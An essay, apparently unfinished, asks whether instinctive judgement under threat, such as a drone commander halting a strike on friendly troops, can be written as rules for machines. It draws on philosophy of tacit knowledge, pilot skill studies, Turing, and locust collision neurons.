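# Can instinctive human judgement under threat be written as rules for machines?

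## What is the dispute about?

People who face a sudden threat often act before they can say why. A driver swerves or a soldier holds fire, and can explain the decision only later, if at all. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers have long disagreed about whether anyone could write such judgement as rules for a machine. The disagreement matters in practice because engineers now design machines, including some armed drones, that could act in these situations without a human operator.

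An incident from the war in Afghanistan raises most of the issues in dispute. *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?*, a 2010 article by Anderson in *Discover*, describes it. In August 2007, Colonel David Sullivan of the US Air Force was making his rounds at Creech Air Force Base, outside Las Vegas. A pilot under his command was flying a Reaper, a remotely controlled armed drone, over eastern Afghanistan, about 7,500 miles away, and had found four men on a hilltop. It was two in the morning there, when goatherds were unlikely to be out. The hilltop was a good place from which to ambush an American raiding party that was only hours away, and nobody had reported coalition soldiers there. The people in the control room agreed that the men were insurgents, and Sullivan ordered the ten-minute launch sequence for a Hellfire missile.

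Then Sullivan noticed that two of the men were doing sit-ups and push-ups. He had watched small Taliban units for years, and in his experience they did not exercise. American commanders on the ground checked with their field units one last time, and on the infrared feed Sullivan saw one of the figures pick up a portable phone. The four men were American troops, and he stopped the strike with minutes to spare.

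Some details may be wrong. Sullivan is the only witness Anderson quotes, and the U.S. Air Force announced in October 2007, in *Reaper UAV now flying in Afghanistan*, that the Reaper had made its first flight there on 25 September. Either the month or the aircraft is probably wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on which.

Anderson's article ends with a question that Sullivan said he would ask people in robotics and artificial intelligence: "How will they build software to scratch that gut instinct or sixth sense?" Opponents of autonomous weapons later quoted the question in two papers, *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012), which calls for a ban on robots that select and kill people on their own, and *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (Sharkey and Suchman, 2013).

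### What "instinct" covers

Instinctive judgement is the everyday term for fast, unreasoned judgement, and it covers two different things, defensive reactions and expert intuition. A defensive reaction is an inborn response to danger, such as freezing, flinching or fleeing. Freezing, in which the animal stops moving and its heart briefly slows, is the best-studied example in rodents. People seem to do something similar when a threat is distant but inescapable, according to *Centralized gaze as an adaptive component of defensive states in humans*, and researchers can measure it as a drop in body sway. Expert intuition is fast judgement that a person has learned through experience, and the person may be unable to say what it is based on.

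Kotler, Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues (2025), in *Flow and intuition*, distinguish reflex from intuition by whether the response needs practice. An infant pulls its hand off a hot stove the first time it touches one, but the feeling that one should not walk down a certain alley comes only after a history of cues and consequences. They also distinguish the two by what the cue produces. Heat on the skin produces the movement directly, whereas the cue in the alley produces a readiness to act, which then draws the person into acting. A withdrawal reflex is therefore rather like a rule, with one kind of input and one movement, and the alley is the harder case for a programmer. Kotler and colleagues caution against dividing the two too sharply, since behaviour runs along a continuum from rigid to malleable.

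Sullivan's decision only partly fits the label "instinct". He was in a trailer in Nevada and in no personal danger, so his own defensive reactions had little to do with it. He had minutes to decide, whereas a driver has a fraction of a second, and he could say afterwards exactly what had bothered him. *Intuition in chess* summarises an account by the psychologists Gobet and Chassy, who list five characteristics of expert intuition: rapid perception of the key features, no awareness of how one reached the decision, emotion, a grasp of the situation as a whole, and decisions that are right more often than chance. Sullivan plainly picked out a key feature, but he was at least partly aware of how it led him to doubt. A single success also cannot show that his hunches were right more often than chance, and a few minutes earlier, despite his experience, he had accepted that the four men were insurgents.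 He had something close to expert intuition, and it led him to make a deliberate check.

### Stating a judgement and codifying it

The push-ups were a cue, an observable feature of a situation that bears on the judgement. Speed of approach is another. Experts rely on tacit knowledge for much of what they do with cues. It shows in their actions, but they cannot fully put it into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the idea by saying that we know more than we can tell, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a related point about skill central to his criticism of artificial intelligence.

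An explicit rule is an instruction, stated in full beforehand, that links checkable conditions to an action, such as "If the target is within 20 feet of a civilian, do not fire." This report distinguishes between "articulable" and "codifiable", which are often used as synonyms. Knowledge is articulable if the person who has it can state it, and codifiable if a finite set of explicit rules can capture it, whoever writes them.

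Knowledge can be codifiable without being articulable. Native English speakers say "a big red ball" and never "a red big ball", and few could state the rule, but a linguist can listen to them and write it down. The reverse is also possible. Gascoigne and Thornton (2013), in *Knowing how and knowing that*, a chapter of their book on tacit knowledge, reject both the principle that people can codify all knowledge in terms that hold in any context and the idea that some knowledge cannot be articulated at all. In their view, skilled people can always convey what they know, but sometimes only on the spot and by demonstration, with words such as "this", "here" and "now". An instructor who points at a screen and says "they don't sit like that" has articulated something, but a programmer could do very little with it.

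In *Tacit Knowledge*, a review of the book, Meek (2013) objects that this reverses Polanyi's view. On Meek's reading, Polanyi holds that all knowing relies on things the knower is not attending to at the time, so tacit knowledge is not a special leftover category. Meek can drive a passenger to the airport while talking philosophy, and could also teach that passenger to drive. People may be able to state their grounds at another time, but not while relying on them. This describes Sullivan quite well. It also shows how little his explanation helps a programmer, because he named one cue after the event, while a programmer would have to state beforehand every cue that should stop a launch.

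### The two positions

The simplest case against programming such judgement is that a machine can do only what someone can specify, and nobody can specify this. Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics, argues that a computer can carry out any procedure a person can write in a programming language, much as a knitter follows a pattern, but the programmer has to spell out every element in enough detail for the computer to operate on it. Soldiers must tell combatants from civilians, and Sharkey finds no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and a protocol of 1977 describes a civilian only as a person who is not a combatant.

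The opposing position is that judgement which works must be responding to something, and that with enough effort people can identify it and build it into a machine. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave the classic statement of this position in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They proposed a two-month, ten-man study based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can "in principle be so precisely described" that a machine could simulate it. They thought a shortage of good programs was a bigger obstacle than the limits of the machines. The conjecture did not commit them to hand-written rules, since their list of topics included networks of artificial neurons and programs that improve themselves.

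Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, tried to write such rules for weapons. In 2009 he finished a three-year project for the US Army on an "ethical governor", a program that reviews each proposed use of lethal force and can forbid it. According to Anderson, the rules in Arkin's simulations barred the drone from dropping a 500-pound bomb within 2,000 feet of noncombatants unless the target was critical. The distance was 20 feet for a Hellfire missile and one foot for a machine gun.

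These rules are fully explicit, but they would not have helped on Sullivan's hilltop. The governor relies on other software to have already told friend from enemy. There is no mention of civilians near the four men, so the distance rules would presumably have allowed the missile to be fired. Arkin had written rules for the part of the decision that was not in doubt that night. Sharkey likewise objects, in general terms, that the governor depends entirely on information from systems that nobody had yet built.

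### Four claims that people run together

"You can't program instinct" can mean at least four things: that people cannot state the rules behind their judgement, that no usable set of rules exists, that no machine can match the judgement, or that nobody should hand the judgement to a machine. Speakers switch between these claims, often within a paragraph. Each can be true while the next is false, as small changes to the Reaper case show.

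Suppose Sullivan had felt uneasy about the four figures but had never been able to say why. He could not have stated his rule, but a usable rule might still have existed. An analyst with years of drone footage could have noticed that Taliban units on night watch do not exercise, and could have written an instruction to halt the countdown and call every nearby unit again whenever a figure exercises. A cruder rule, to call the field units once more before every launch whatever the people on the screen are doing, would also have worked. That call seems to have settled who the men were. Rules of this sort do not require access to the expert's mind, but following them takes time, which will not be available on some nights.

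Now suppose that no usable set of rules exists. Next time the soldiers might give themselves away by throwing a football or by how they space themselves along a path, rather than by doing push-ups, and no author could list every such sign in advance. A complete list might exist in some abstract sense, but it would not be usable if it were too long for anyone to write or check. A machine trained on thousands of recordings of known units might still match Sullivan. It would have a learned policy, which is a mapping from situations to actions that a machine acquires from examples or from trial and error. A learned policy is a computation, so in a sense it follows rules, but these are not explicit rules because nobody has stated its conditions beforehand in terms that a person could check.

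Sharkey's point about the missing definition of a civilian supports the claim that nobody can write the rules. To conclude from it that no machine can do the job, one must also assume that machines need written rules. Sharkey also cites poor sensors and the lack of common-sense reasoning. He offers his strongest conclusion, that human-level discrimination may be computationally intractable, as a suspicion.

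Even if no machine will ever be as good as Sullivan at this, it could still be right to give a machine part of the decision. An air force might let a program cancel launches but never order them, because a mistaken cancellation loses a target, while a mistaken launch could have killed four American soldiers. Or an enemy might jam the satellite link, the example Peter Singer, a specialist on military robots at the Brookings Institution, gives in Anderson's article to explain the pressure for autonomy. Sullivan could not then see the hilltop, and the choice would be between relying on the machine's judgement and abandoning the mission. How the machine compares with an experienced colonel would no longer be the only thing that matters.

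The objection to handing over the decision can also be made without doubting the machine's ability. Sharkey would still object to a program that would have stopped this strike and every other strike that Sullivan would have stopped, because a robot is not an agent that anyone can hold to account. When something goes wrong, the blame could fall on the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the officials who chose to deploy it. The founding paper of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sharkey helped to draft, states that machines should not be allowed to decide to kill people, and it makes no exception for accurate ones. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and a co-founder of the committee, has also asked for a test to prove that the technology can discriminate. Passing such a test would answer the doubt about ability, but the objection about accountability would remain.

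### Three things "encoding" can mean

"Encoding a judgement" can also mean several things. In the least demanding sense, the program matches a person's choices, so it halts the launches that Sullivan would halt and lets the others proceed. In a stricter sense, it copies the process behind those choices. Like Sullivan, it compares what it detects with a long memory of how such units behave and finds a mismatch. In the strictest sense, it acts for the same reasons as Sullivan, who stopped because the men might be on his own side and killing them would have been a terrible mistake.

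Sharkey gives an example that separates the first of these from the last. The owner of a care home saves money by turning down the heating, and elderly residents get hypothermia. The law then forces the owner to install a thermostat with a fixed, safe setting. The thermostat does what a decent owner would have done, but nobody would call it ethical, because the people who had it installed made the moral decision.

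Arkin's work contains a more curious case. Arkin proposed that a robot might need something like guilt, and modelled it as a single number. As Sharkey and Suchman describe it, the number goes up each time the system registers an ethical violation, for which it relies on human input, and once it passes a set maximum the weapon stops firing:

IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = 0

Here V_guilt is the current level of "guilt", Max_guilt is the threshold, and setting the last term to zero withdraws permission to use lethal force. People who feel guilty sometimes stop what they are doing, so the rule matches one effect of guilt. But it copies very little of the process behind that effect, and the machine has none of a guilty person's reasons for stopping. Sharkey and Suchman suggest that "weapons disabler" would be a more neutral name.

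How much this matters depends on what one wants from the machine. Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College, in War Room's *Meat Versus Machines*, think that asking for a human-like process confuses ways with ends. If the aim is only to avoid killing one's own soldiers, matching human choices looks like enough. But a match can be tested only on the cases at hand, and two programs that agree on all of those may differ on the next one. A program that halts for push-ups and a program that halts for anything a Taliban unit would not do would both spare the four men on the hilltop, but only the second would spare the soldiers with the football.

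## Why might instinct resist being written as rules?

To spare the soldiers with the football as well as the ones doing push-ups, someone would have to write a program that halts for anything a Taliban unit would not do. Many people doubt that anyone could, and their reasoning usually comes down to this:

1. Nobody fully understands the processes behind instinctive judgement.
2. Nobody can state what nobody understands.
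3. Nobody can program what nobody can state.
4. So nobody can program instinctive judgement.

The argument borrows from four philosophers, Polanyi, Gilbert Ryle, Ludwig Wittgenstein and Hubert Dreyfus, none of whom put it in quite this form.

### Polanyi on skills and faces

People can cycle for years without knowing how they keep their balance, or while being completely mistaken about it. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explains this by distinguishing between attending to a thing and relying on it while attending to something else. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on the bat, and if he looks at the bat he misses the stroke. Recognising a face works in the same way. Witnesses could assemble a suspect's likeness from a British police file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, but the picture still served only as one clue among others. The economist David Autor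 later called the difficulty of automating such knowledge "Polanyi's paradox".

Polanyi gives a laboratory example of a gut feeling about danger. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but they named the wrong syllables when questioned.

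The subjects could not have stated the rule they were responding to, but the experimenters could, because they had chosen the syllables. The rule was short, explicit and complete: if the syllable is on the list, expect a shock. Polanyi accepts that outsiders can sometimes find what the performer cannot tell. For example, he grants that motion studies, which record a skilled worker's movements, can identify some of the muscular acts that make up a skill. But he argues that people had the skill before anyone identified those acts.

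He does think that such studies are always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the separate movements must still discover the knack of putting them together. Similarly, an instructor's words work only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry them out, so the pupil ends up knowing something the instructor never said. This is a bigger problem for programmers than the shock experiment is, because an instruction that works for a person may be useless to a machine that cannot supply the missing part.

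### Ryle and Wittgenstein on applying a rule

Ryle gave the best-known argument about that missing part in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, his 1945 presidential address to the Aristotelian Society. He rejected the idea that an action is intelligent only if the person first considers some proposition, such as a rule, and then acts on it. People can consider a rule well or badly, and if doing it well required considering a further rule, and so on, no intelligent action could ever begin. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, uses the example of instructions that involve screws. Following them requires knowing how to use a screwdriver, and at least some skills must work without instructions, because otherwise each set of instructions would require another, without end.

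Ryle also imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent learns to recite them all on demand but still plays badly. He may not think of the right maxim when he needs it, or he may not see how it applies.

Ryle's regress has to stop at something that acts without consulting a rule, and in a computer it stops at the hardware. The circuits carry out an instruction without first deciding how to follow it, so the computer is unlike the stupid chess player, who knows many maxims but not when to use them. The programmer has to break the task down into operations that the hardware can already perform. That may be hopeless for a task such as telling a soldier from a goatherd, but the regress does not prove that it is.

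Ryle says that principles govern skilled performance, and that one can always explain "in principle, if not in practice" why a skilled person tends to succeed. He gives the example of logic. People reasoned well long before Aristotle, and logicians later extracted formulas from that reasoning and taught them to beginners. But he denies that good reasoners must have been consulting the formulas all along.

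Wittgenstein argues that stating a rule does not ensure that someone will apply it as intended. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he describes a pupil who has learned to add two, does so correctly up to 1,000, and then writes 1,004 and 1,008. The pupil believes he is going on in the same way. A second rule explaining how to read the first would not help, because he could misread that too. Wittgenstein answers that training and custom connect a rule with its applications. Julia Tanney quotes him in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*: "I have been trained to react to this sign in a particular way."

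The rule "halt the countdown if a figure exercises" does not make clear whether it covers a man at prayer, who repeatedly bows and kneels and could look much like a man exercising on an infrared feed. A programmer would have to replace "exercises" with some measurement of movement, which the machine would then apply in the same way every time. The risk is that, in a case the rule's author never considered, the measurement will give a result the author did not intend.

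### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

For decades most philosophers accepted Ryle's view that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson challenged it in 2001. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* quotes their definition, under which Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if there is a way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride. She must also grasp this fact "under a practical mode of presentation", which means, roughly, as someone who can act on it would.

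If they are right, skill is knowledge of facts, and facts seem like things one can write down. They answer the regress argument by denying that people must contemplate a fact to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the philosopher Carl Ginet's example of someone who turns a doorknob automatically when leaving a room. Her action shows she knows that turning it will open the door, but she need not formulate the thought.

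Ryle's defenders have several answers. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, replies that the doorknob example shows only that people do not consciously contemplate such facts, which Ryle's argument never required. Noë also offers what he thinks is a better regress argument. Grasping a fact requires concepts, and having the concept "red" is probably an ability to apply it to red things, not knowledge of more facts about redness. If so, knowing facts depends on knowing how. Tanney objects that saying the right knowledge is simply "triggered" at the right moment does not explain why it comes up then, which is what needed explaining.

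There is also a simple counterexample. A swimming instructor points to someone in the pool and truthfully tells a beginner that she could swim that way too. The beginner believes it, and so knows a relevant fact, but she would still drown. Stanley and Williamson's practical mode of presentation is supposed to exclude this case. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that it doesn't, and other critics think it reintroduces know-how under another name.

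The outcome of this debate matters less to a programmer than one might expect. If Stanley and Williamson are right, the fact that the expert knows may still be of the form "*this* is a way to do it", and a programmer can't code that without a description of what "this" refers to. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Know How*, the book in which Stanley later developed the view, criticises him for saying surprisingly little about what a "way" of doing something is, which is what a programmer needs to know. If Ryle is right, an observer might still extract usable principles from what skilled people do, as the logicians did.

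The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has proposed a version of Stanley and Williamson's view that is relevant to machines. She models practical knowledge on computer programs, which break a task into the smallest operations that a system can execute. But we would have to study pilots and soldiers to find out whether their judgement can be divided in this way, because analysing the word "knows" cannot tell us.

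### The Dreyfus brothers and the pilots

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, studied that question in pilots, with funding from the US Air Force. The Air Force was then training its pilots for emergencies with a method called Boldface, in which they memorised fixed responses printed in bold type in the flight manual. *The Scope, Limits, and Training Implications of Three Models* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1979) begins by describing what a complete set of rules for emergencies would require. Whoever wrote the rules would have to list every cue that a person can recognise without understanding the situation, such as altitude, runway length or the engine-fire light. Each cue would need categories and a rule for sorting readings into them. For example, a runway under 4,000 feet might count as short. A final set of rules would link each combination of categories to a response.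 If the altitude is 200 feet, the runway is short and the aircraft is just above its near end, the pilot abandons the landing by pulling back on the yoke and advancing the throttle.

A computer could follow such rules, and the Dreyfuses accept that beginners do something similar. But they argue that experienced pilots instead remember many typical situations and see the present one as similar to one of these, without asking in what respect. An appropriate action comes to mind with the memory, as do the other situations that the present one might turn into.

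A year later, *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980) divided the change into stages. The novice pilot reads the instruments and follows rules about the readings. The competent pilot recognises patterns such as "high in the landing approach envelope", which people learn from examples, not definitions, and knows guidelines for correcting them. For the proficient pilot, some of these patterns stand out and others recede, depending on the pilot's aim. A pilot who intends to land ignores the terrain beyond the runway, but it becomes crucial if the landing starts to go wrong. The proficient pilot still works out what to do from maxims, whereas the expert simply sees what to do. Expert pilots report that they no longer feel they are flying an aeroplane, only that they are flying. Mastery, the fifth stage, consists of moments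 when the expert stops monitoring the performance and becomes absorbed in it, and it adds no new mental ability. In the version that became well known, the stages are novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert (Kunst, *Skill acquisition and definition*).

The Dreyfuses reject the idea that experts still follow the rules they learned, only unconsciously, arguing that it cannot explain why experts' performance changes in style and improves so much. Experts who start paying attention to the elementary steps do worse than beginners, and a touch typist who tries to remember which finger types "b" often cannot. The Dreyfuses also cite an Air Force study in which De Maio and colleagues asked student pilots and instructors to spot abnormal instrument readings. The instructors were faster and more accurate. The students appeared to scan in systematic patterns, but the researchers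 could find no such pattern in the instructors' scanning.

This is good evidence that experts have stopped using the rules of their training, but weaker evidence that no rules describe what they do now. Switching to a different and better set of rules would also change the style of a performance and improve it, and a scan could look patternless while following a rule if each glance depended on what the last dial showed. The Dreyfuses partly concede this in their 1980 report, where they write that no argument in principle rules out abstract rules stored in the brain, though they see "not a shred of experimental evidence" for them. Their account of flying also relies on interviews with pilots and on instruction manuals. If experts cannot tell how they reach their decisions, it is unclear why we should trust their impression that no rules are involved.

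Some contrary evidence came from a November 1978 conference in San Francisco, where the Dreyfuses also spoke. The proceedings, *Aircrew Emergency Decision Training* (Lucaccini, 1979), include Antonio Leal's summary of a study of Navy helicopter pilots. Interviews indicated that the pilots' decisions generally followed one of several well-known decision rules, such as taking the first option that is good enough, although the pilots did not know these rules and were not trying to follow them. Rules this loose fit many decisions, so the finding is suggestive at best.

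The Dreyfuses also pointed out that in 1979 no formal program could recognise faces, read handwriting accurately or understand a simple children's story, and that the best chess programs had not reached master level. Machines now do all of these things. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by searching an enormous number of positions and scoring them with a method that people had largely designed by hand. The other successes mostly came from machines that learned from examples. So the Dreyfuses were wrong, at least about chess, to take these failures as permanent limits of formal programs, but they were largely right that hand-written rules would not be enough for faces and stories.

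### Whose understanding is missing?

The first premise of the argument is that nobody fully understands instinctive judgement. This could mean that the people who make the judgement cannot explain it, like the subjects in the shock experiment, or that scientists cannot. Experts often cannot fully explain their own judgement, but that does not limit what an outside observer can discover. If the premise is about scientists, it is true for now, because neuroscientists have only a partial account of how the brain responds to threat.

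The next step in the argument, that nobody can state what nobody understands, is much weaker, because people can often state a rule that does the job without understanding the process it replaces. Ward Edwards, a decision theorist and amateur pilot who also spoke at the San Francisco conference, gave an example. The law allowed him to make an instrument approach to land when the cloud ceiling was as low as 200 feet. He never did, because he had set himself a "personal minimum" of 400 feet.

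A pilot who follows that rule does not have to judge, under stress and in worsening weather, whether an approach feels safe. Edwards needed to know only which ceilings had proved manageable, not how pilots form such feelings. The rule will sometimes send Edwards away from an airport where he could have landed, so it does not match an excellent pilot's judgement. But it may keep him alive more reliably than his own judgement, since he described his ability to think clearly on the spur of the moment as "reasonably marginal".

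A defender of the argument could reply that a single number for the cloud ceiling avoids the judgement without capturing it. That is a fair complaint if the aim is to reproduce what the best pilot would do in every approach, which would take a rule with more cues. But finding out whether such a rule exists means looking for it. The premise is that the search must fail, and ignorance of the process is not enough to show that.

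### Turing on rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

The mathematician Alan Turing dealt with this inference from ignorance to impossibility long before the Air Force studies. In his paper on machine intelligence, Turing (1950) considers an objection called "the argument from informality of behaviour". It begins with the claim that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. A person might have a rule to stop at a red traffic light and go at a green one, but a fault might make both appear together. They may decide that stopping is safest, but that may cause some further difficulty later. Turing agrees that it appears impossible to write rules for every eventuality, even those that arise from traffic lights.

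Turing rejects the argument, as he reconstructs it, that people cannot be machines because anyone who lived by a definite set of rules of conduct would be a mere machine, and nobody has such a set. This is a fallacy. Every general is an officer, but if Sullivan was not a general, he could still have been an officer of another rank.

Turing suspects that the argument seems convincing because people confuse two kinds of rule. "Rules of conduct" are precepts, such as "Stop if you see red lights", which a person can be conscious of and act on. "Laws of behaviour" are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak".

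The argument's logic improves if it refers to laws of behaviour instead of rules of conduct. Anything that such laws govern is a machine of some sort, and any machine is subject to such laws, so a creature without them could not be a machine. But the premise that humans are such creatures is then harder to defend. People can easily convince themselves that they have no complete rules of conduct, but not so easily that no complete laws govern their behaviour. Such laws can be found only by scientific observation, and an observer could never say that the search had gone on long enough to show that there are none. The same reply applies to the Dreyfuses' remark that philosophers have failed for 2,000 years to formalise any aspect of everyday performance.

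Turing supports this with a small program he wrote for the Manchester computer, which used only 1,000 units of storage. When given a sixteen-figure number, the machine replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they had not tried. An observer who knew only the replies might well decide that the machine followed no rule, even though it was following one that Turing had written.

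This answers the claim that human behaviour must be lawless because nobody has found its laws, but it is much less encouraging for anyone who wants to write those laws down. If observers cannot recover a program of 1,000 units from its replies, they may have little chance of recovering Sullivan's judgement from a record of his decisions. Experimenters have some advantages over Turing's imagined observer, since they can study the brain as well as the behaviour, and Sullivan could give them at least one useful hint. But a law of behaviour might turn out to be a description of billions of nerve cells, which would not be an explicit rule in the sense used here because nobody on a hilltop could check its conditions. Turing shows that people may well be machines of some kind, but he leaves open whether anyone can write usable rules for what they do.

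### Can a machine do what nobody can state?

The third premise, that nobody can program what nobody can state, is nearly true by definition if "program" means writing explicit rules, but false if it means building a machine that does the job. The Dreyfuses themselves describe a counterexample, in which engineers had built devices that recognised fingerprints with optical holograms. When light reflected from a reference object illuminates a hologram of a scene, bright spots appear wherever that object occurs in the scene. Nobody has to list the features that make two prints alike, and recognition is more reliable for more intricate shapes.

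The Dreyfuses mention the device to show that recognition by overall similarity need not be mysterious. They suggest that the brain might work on some such principle, and that physics could then explain it even if no list of features did. They were arguing against the assumption that a skill must consist of rules applied to separate features, as a digital computer program of the time did. They were not arguing that skilled judgement is beyond any machine.

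Turing avoided the premise in a different way. He estimated that sixty people, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day, might take fifty years to program a machine that could imitate an adult in conversation. He therefore proposed building a simpler machine and teaching it. He pointed out that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the machine. Given this, he wrote, the view that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do "appears strange". Later engineers would call what the machine acquires from its teacher a learned policy.

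The argument therefore supports only the claim that explicit rules cannot copy the grounds of a judgement if nobody can state those grounds. Its defenders usually draw a broader conclusion.

### Relevance cannot be listed in advance

One form of the argument, which concerns which facts are relevant, survives these objections because it does not depend on a mystery about the brain or on what experts say about themselves. The Dreyfuses reached it by asking how an instructor would teach pilots to recognise emergencies from definitions. The instructor would have to list the facts that identify each type of emergency. But the more types there are, the more facts might matter, and checking them takes time that a pilot in an emergency may not have. A pilot can save time by using the most important facts to guess a few likely emergencies and then looking for confirmation, and AI researchers in the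 1970s were designing programs that worked in a similar way. The Dreyfuses think this eases the problem without removing it, since finer distinctions still take more time.

Worse, facts do not come labelled as relevant. The terrain beyond the runway matters to a pilot who may have to abandon the landing, but hardly at all to one who is about to touch down safely. Push-ups are irrelevant to almost every military decision, yet on one night they should have stopped a missile. A programmer could add a rule about when push-ups matter, but that rule would have exceptions, such as a Taliban unit that also does push-ups, and the programmer would then need another rule about when the exceptions apply. Ryle's regress does become a problem here, because the hardware can stop it for a rule that someone has written but cannot supply a rule that nobody thought to write. Philosophers often call this difficulty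 the frame problem, a name borrowed from a narrower puzzle in logic. John McDowell and the moral particularists make a related claim about ethics.

In San Francisco, Edwards replied that pilots should hardly ever have to make decisions in an emergency, because people on the ground can work out the likely emergencies beforehand and train pilots to recognise them. He had helped to write simulated emergencies for NASA's crewed space programme. Its "mission rules" covered so many possible failures that he found it extremely hard to invent an emergency that required anyone to make a decision. The head of the simulation staff told him that every emergency in a real flight had already come up in a simulation. Edwards admitted that no training could cover everything, but he thought that a few categories, such as ceiling, visibility, icing and thunderstorms, captured most of what mattered to a pilot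 about the weather. He said that in at least 90 per cent of the cases he knew of, a pilot had to make an emergency decision in the air only because someone had failed to analyse the problem on the ground.

Edwards and the Dreyfuses both think that skilled pilots recognise situations rather than reason their way through them, but they disagree about what pilots recognise. Edwards describes a situation inside the cockpit as a "template", a specific set of stimuli that someone can write down, while the Dreyfuses think pilots recognise a resemblance to past cases that no set of stimuli defines.

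His reply is convincing for aircraft because, as he explains, an aeroplane is not particularly complicated and a pilot in trouble has few options, often only one. Many more kinds of event can happen on a hilltop in a war, and an enemy, unlike the weather, can learn what is on the list and avoid it. A fallback rule such as "if anything is odd, wait and check" would help in some of the unlisted cases. It would have served Sullivan well, since he had minutes to spare and little to lose by telephoning. But a machine cannot check whether something is "odd" until somebody defines the word. Waiting can also be dangerous, as a driver who stops for safety at Turing's faulty traffic light may be hit from behind.

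Nobody can list every fact that might be relevant, but the best reply to the problem of relevance doesn't depend on such a list. Nobody ever gave Sullivan one, and his experience was enough to make the push-ups stand out. His brain is a finite physical system, so such a system can pick out a relevant fact that no one has listed, though his earlier mistake about the four men shows that it can also fail. A machine might acquire a similar sensitivity from experience. Accepting this reply means giving up on a complete set of hand-written rules for open-ended situations. The reply removes the reason for thinking that no machine could notice the push-ups, though it doesn't guarantee that any particular machine will.

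## How much is understood of the brain's response to threat?

Neuroscientists cannot yet explain how Sullivan's brain made the push-ups stand out. They can explain simpler responses to danger much better, and they have a formula for one response in insects. The premise that nobody understands instinctive judgement is therefore truer of some judgements than of others, and anyone who wants to write rules needs to know how well each judgement is understood.

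### A formula for a collision

Behind each eye, a locust has a large nerve cell that fires vigorously when something approaches on a collision course. Each of its pulses sets off a pulse in a second cell, whose long fibre runs to the nerve centres that control jumping and flight. For *Computation of Object Approach by a Wide-Field, Motion-Sensitive Neuron* (1999), Gabbiani, Krapp and Laurent recorded from the second cell in 34 locusts. They fixed each locust's head in place and showed one eye dark squares that grew on a monitor as if approaching.

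The firing rate rose as the square grew, reached a peak and then fell. In any one animal, the peak came a fixed time after the image reached a fixed width on the eye, whatever the object's size or speed. The width was between 15 and 40 degrees, depending on the animal, and the delay was between 15 and 35 milliseconds. Dimming the background, reducing the contrast or warming the locust by about ten degrees did not change the timing. Gabbiani and colleagues described the response with this formula:

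firing rate at time t = g[ψ(t − δ) × e^(−αθ(t − δ))]

Here θ is the image's width, measured as an angle in radians, ψ is the speed at which each edge moves outwards, and δ is the delay. The constant α is 1 divided by the tangent of half the animal's threshold width, and g is a curve that converts the product into a firing rate. Faster edges raise the response and a larger image damps it. At first the response rises because the edges speed up faster than the damping grows, but the damping is exponential and eventually brings the response down. Gabbiani and colleagues showed that no other combination of width and edge speed would always put the peak at the same width.

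One of their locusts had an α of 4.7 and a delay of 27 milliseconds. If a square 20 centimetres across approaches it at 2 metres per second, the formula gives these values:

| Time before collision | Width of image | Edge speed (ψ) | Damping (e^(−αθ)) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ms | 5.7° | 2.9° per second | 0.625 | 1.8 |
| 500 ms | 11.4° | 11.3° per second | 0.392 | 4.4 |
| 235 ms | 24.0° | 49.6° per second | 0.139 | 6.9 |
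| 100 ms | 53.1° | 229° per second | 0.0128 | 2.9 |

The product is largest 235 milliseconds before the collision, when the square is 47 centimetres away and fills 24 degrees of the visual field. Firing peaks 27 milliseconds later, 208 milliseconds before the collision. If the same square came at 10 metres per second, the product would still be largest at 47 centimetres, but firing would peak only 20 milliseconds before the collision. For the smallest and fastest objects, firing peaks after the collision, although the cell starts firing earlier.

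The fit is good but not perfect. The curve g should have been the same for every approach, but it was steeper for large or slow objects, and after fast approaches the firing died down more slowly than it had built up. Once Gabbiani and colleagues allowed for this, they fitted 13 of 15 cells satisfactorily. They did not know how a single cell could multiply two quantities, and suggested studying the locust to find out. Biologists are still adding to the account. *Responses of a locust visual interneuron* (2025) reports that firing dips briefly when an object crossing the field of view turns towards the animal.

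Engineers have copied the locust's cells even though how they work is not fully understood. According to *Non-Linear Neuronal Responses as an Emergent Property of Afferent Networks*, one early model of the cell was later used to help roving robots avoid collisions. *Robustness of Bio-Inspired Visual Systems for Collision Prediction in Critical Robot Traffic* models two such cells, one of which responds only to objects darker than their background. The collision sensor in *Memristor-based biomimetic compound eye for real-time collision detection* relies on the same product of edge speed and exponential damping. It computes this product with memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them.

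Part of the locust's defensive reaction can therefore be written as a rule. But the formula uses only the width of an image and the speed of its edges, so it gives the same result for a ball and a bird whose images grow at the same rate.

### A threshold for flight

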